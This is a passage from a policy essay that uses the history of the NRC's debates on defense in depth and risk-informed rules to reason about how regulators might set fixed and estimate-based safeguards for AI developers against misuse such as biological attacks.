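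The NRC has never fully settled how to combine fixed layers with estimated risk. According to an industry comment recorded by the NRC, the commissioners instructed the agency in 2016 not to develop a formal definition of defense in depth or criteria for judging whether a plant has enough of it. The Breakthrough Institute calls the agency's 2026 rules for advanced reactors a hybrid and complains that they don't clearly define "safe enough" either. The institute expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks. AI developers have no such benchmarks, so vague rules would leave them with even less guidance.

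The best reply is that the exact position of the line matters only if moving it changes what a developer must do. A regulator could count account closures as part of detection or as a separate function, but the choice has little effect if the same tests apply either way. Whether detection is fixed at all matters much more, and the regulator can justify fixing it with the structuralist's argument that detection can catch misuse whose cause nobody predicted. That argument supports fixing a short list of functions, but not a particular device such as the containment spray. Holahan thought the NRC might do better to fight over hard cases than to write guidance that tried to prevent every fight. That is reasonable if the regulator publishes its decisions so that the next developer can learn from them.

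### Does the hybrid hide the disagreement?

When King presented the design, Apostolakis recognized it as the "compromise" from the 1999 paper and joked that the paper would never have been published without it. The disagreement came up again the next morning, according to the NRC's *ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting, January 14, 2000* (2000). Apostolakis wanted the definition of defense in depth to state that its purpose is to manage uncertainty. Robert Budnitz, a former head of research at the NRC, replied that an extra barrier could also reassure a skeptical public, even if engineers were sure they didn't need it. Kress said that society values being able to prevent an accident, stop it early, limit its effects and protect itself. He considered managing uncertainty a byproduct.

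Apostolakis asked why, in that case, nobody demands defense in depth for airliners. Budnitz answered, "Because we've got data." Apostolakis took this as support for his own view, since data reduce uncertainty. But airliners still have to pass the takeoff test, so good data haven't removed every fixed requirement.

The hybrid leaves this disagreement unresolved, but the disagreement has little practical effect for now. AI risk estimates are so uncertain that someone who values layers only as protection against uncertainty would still want all four functions. The two sides would diverge if the estimates became very good. A regulator could prepare for this by recording why it fixed each function. If it required detection because of uncertainty, it could state what evidence would end the requirement. If it required warnings to health authorities because the public is entitled to them, the requirement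 would stay even if estimates improved. Holahan took a similar position on containment. He wouldn't categorically reject a future reactor without containment, but he wanted its designers to face "a relatively high hurdle".

### Counting a layer twice

When the advisory committee on reactors reviewed a later version of the staff's design, it asked whether the staff would invoke defense in depth again at the lower levels after already applying it at the top (NRC, *Proposed Framework for Risk-Informed Changes to the Technical Requirements*, 2000). A regulator that did so could demand two sets of safeguards for one uncertainty. A developer could make the opposite mistake by counting its monitoring twice, first in the calculation to meet the target and again as its reserve against attacks that the calculation leaves out.

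The committee proposed treating uncertainties differently depending on whether the PRA includes them. For those it includes, engineers should use the calculation to decide how much redundancy or margin to add. At the lower levels, they should use structuralist reasoning only for significant uncertainties that the PRA leaves out. An AI developer could follow this by listing each major uncertainty beside the safeguard that covers it. If monitoring has to stop four in five campaigns for the stack to meet its target, the developer can't also count it as spare protection against an unknown kind of jailbreak.

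King and Holahan faced the same question over emergency planning. They assumed in their figures that planning would reduce the risk of early deaths tenfold. Kress pointed out that without credit for this reduction, the limit on large, early releases would have to be ten times stricter. He and Apostolakis suggested giving no credit, and Budnitz warned that nobody could count on an evacuation after a very large earthquake. With no credit given, a plant would still need an emergency plan but would have to meet its target without relying on it.

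DNA screening could have the same status for AI. The developer would leave it out of the calculation for the biological model, so any orders that DNA companies stopped would add protection beyond what the calculation counts. The developer then wouldn't have to wait for Congress to make screening compulsory before releasing the model. But its own safeguards would have to meet the whole target, which could delay some releases that good screening would have made safe.

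### Weakening the variable part under competition

A company in a race has an obvious reason to adjust the part of the hybrid that depends on estimates. The advisory committee found that the staff's framework left room for this. The framework limited the chance of core damage to one in 100 for an infrequent event that could start an accident, but set no such limit for rare events, which are expected less than once in 100,000 years. The committee warned that someone could use "creative definitions" to divide an infrequent event into many rare ones and so avoid the limit.

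An AI developer could do the same with attacks. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any scenario expected more than once in 1,000 years. A developer estimates that its model would lead to one biological attack in 100 years, then splits this scenario into 20, one per pathogen and each expected once in 2,000 years. None now requires extra safeguards, though the total risk hasn't changed. A regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to the total, and by having outsiders draw up the scenarios.

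The fixed minimums also help because they don't depend on the estimate. A developer that halves its estimate of the number of attackers must still stop four in five of the campaigns that get past its filters. The regulator could let developers add safeguards freely but relax them only after outside testers repeat the relevant tests. SUBSAFE has a comparable protection, since the Navy keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing separate so each can be checked independently.

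These protections won't work if the company sets its own minimums. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied some of their safeguards to what competitors do, so competition can weaken the fixed part too. Murley warned the 2000 meeting that "risk-informed" regulation shouldn't become a code word for deregulation. Apostolakis replied that the opposite had happened for 20 years, because the NRC had required more protection whenever a PRA showed that plants needed it. Plant owners had come to resent PRA as a result, but they couldn't ignore a requirement just because a competitor had.
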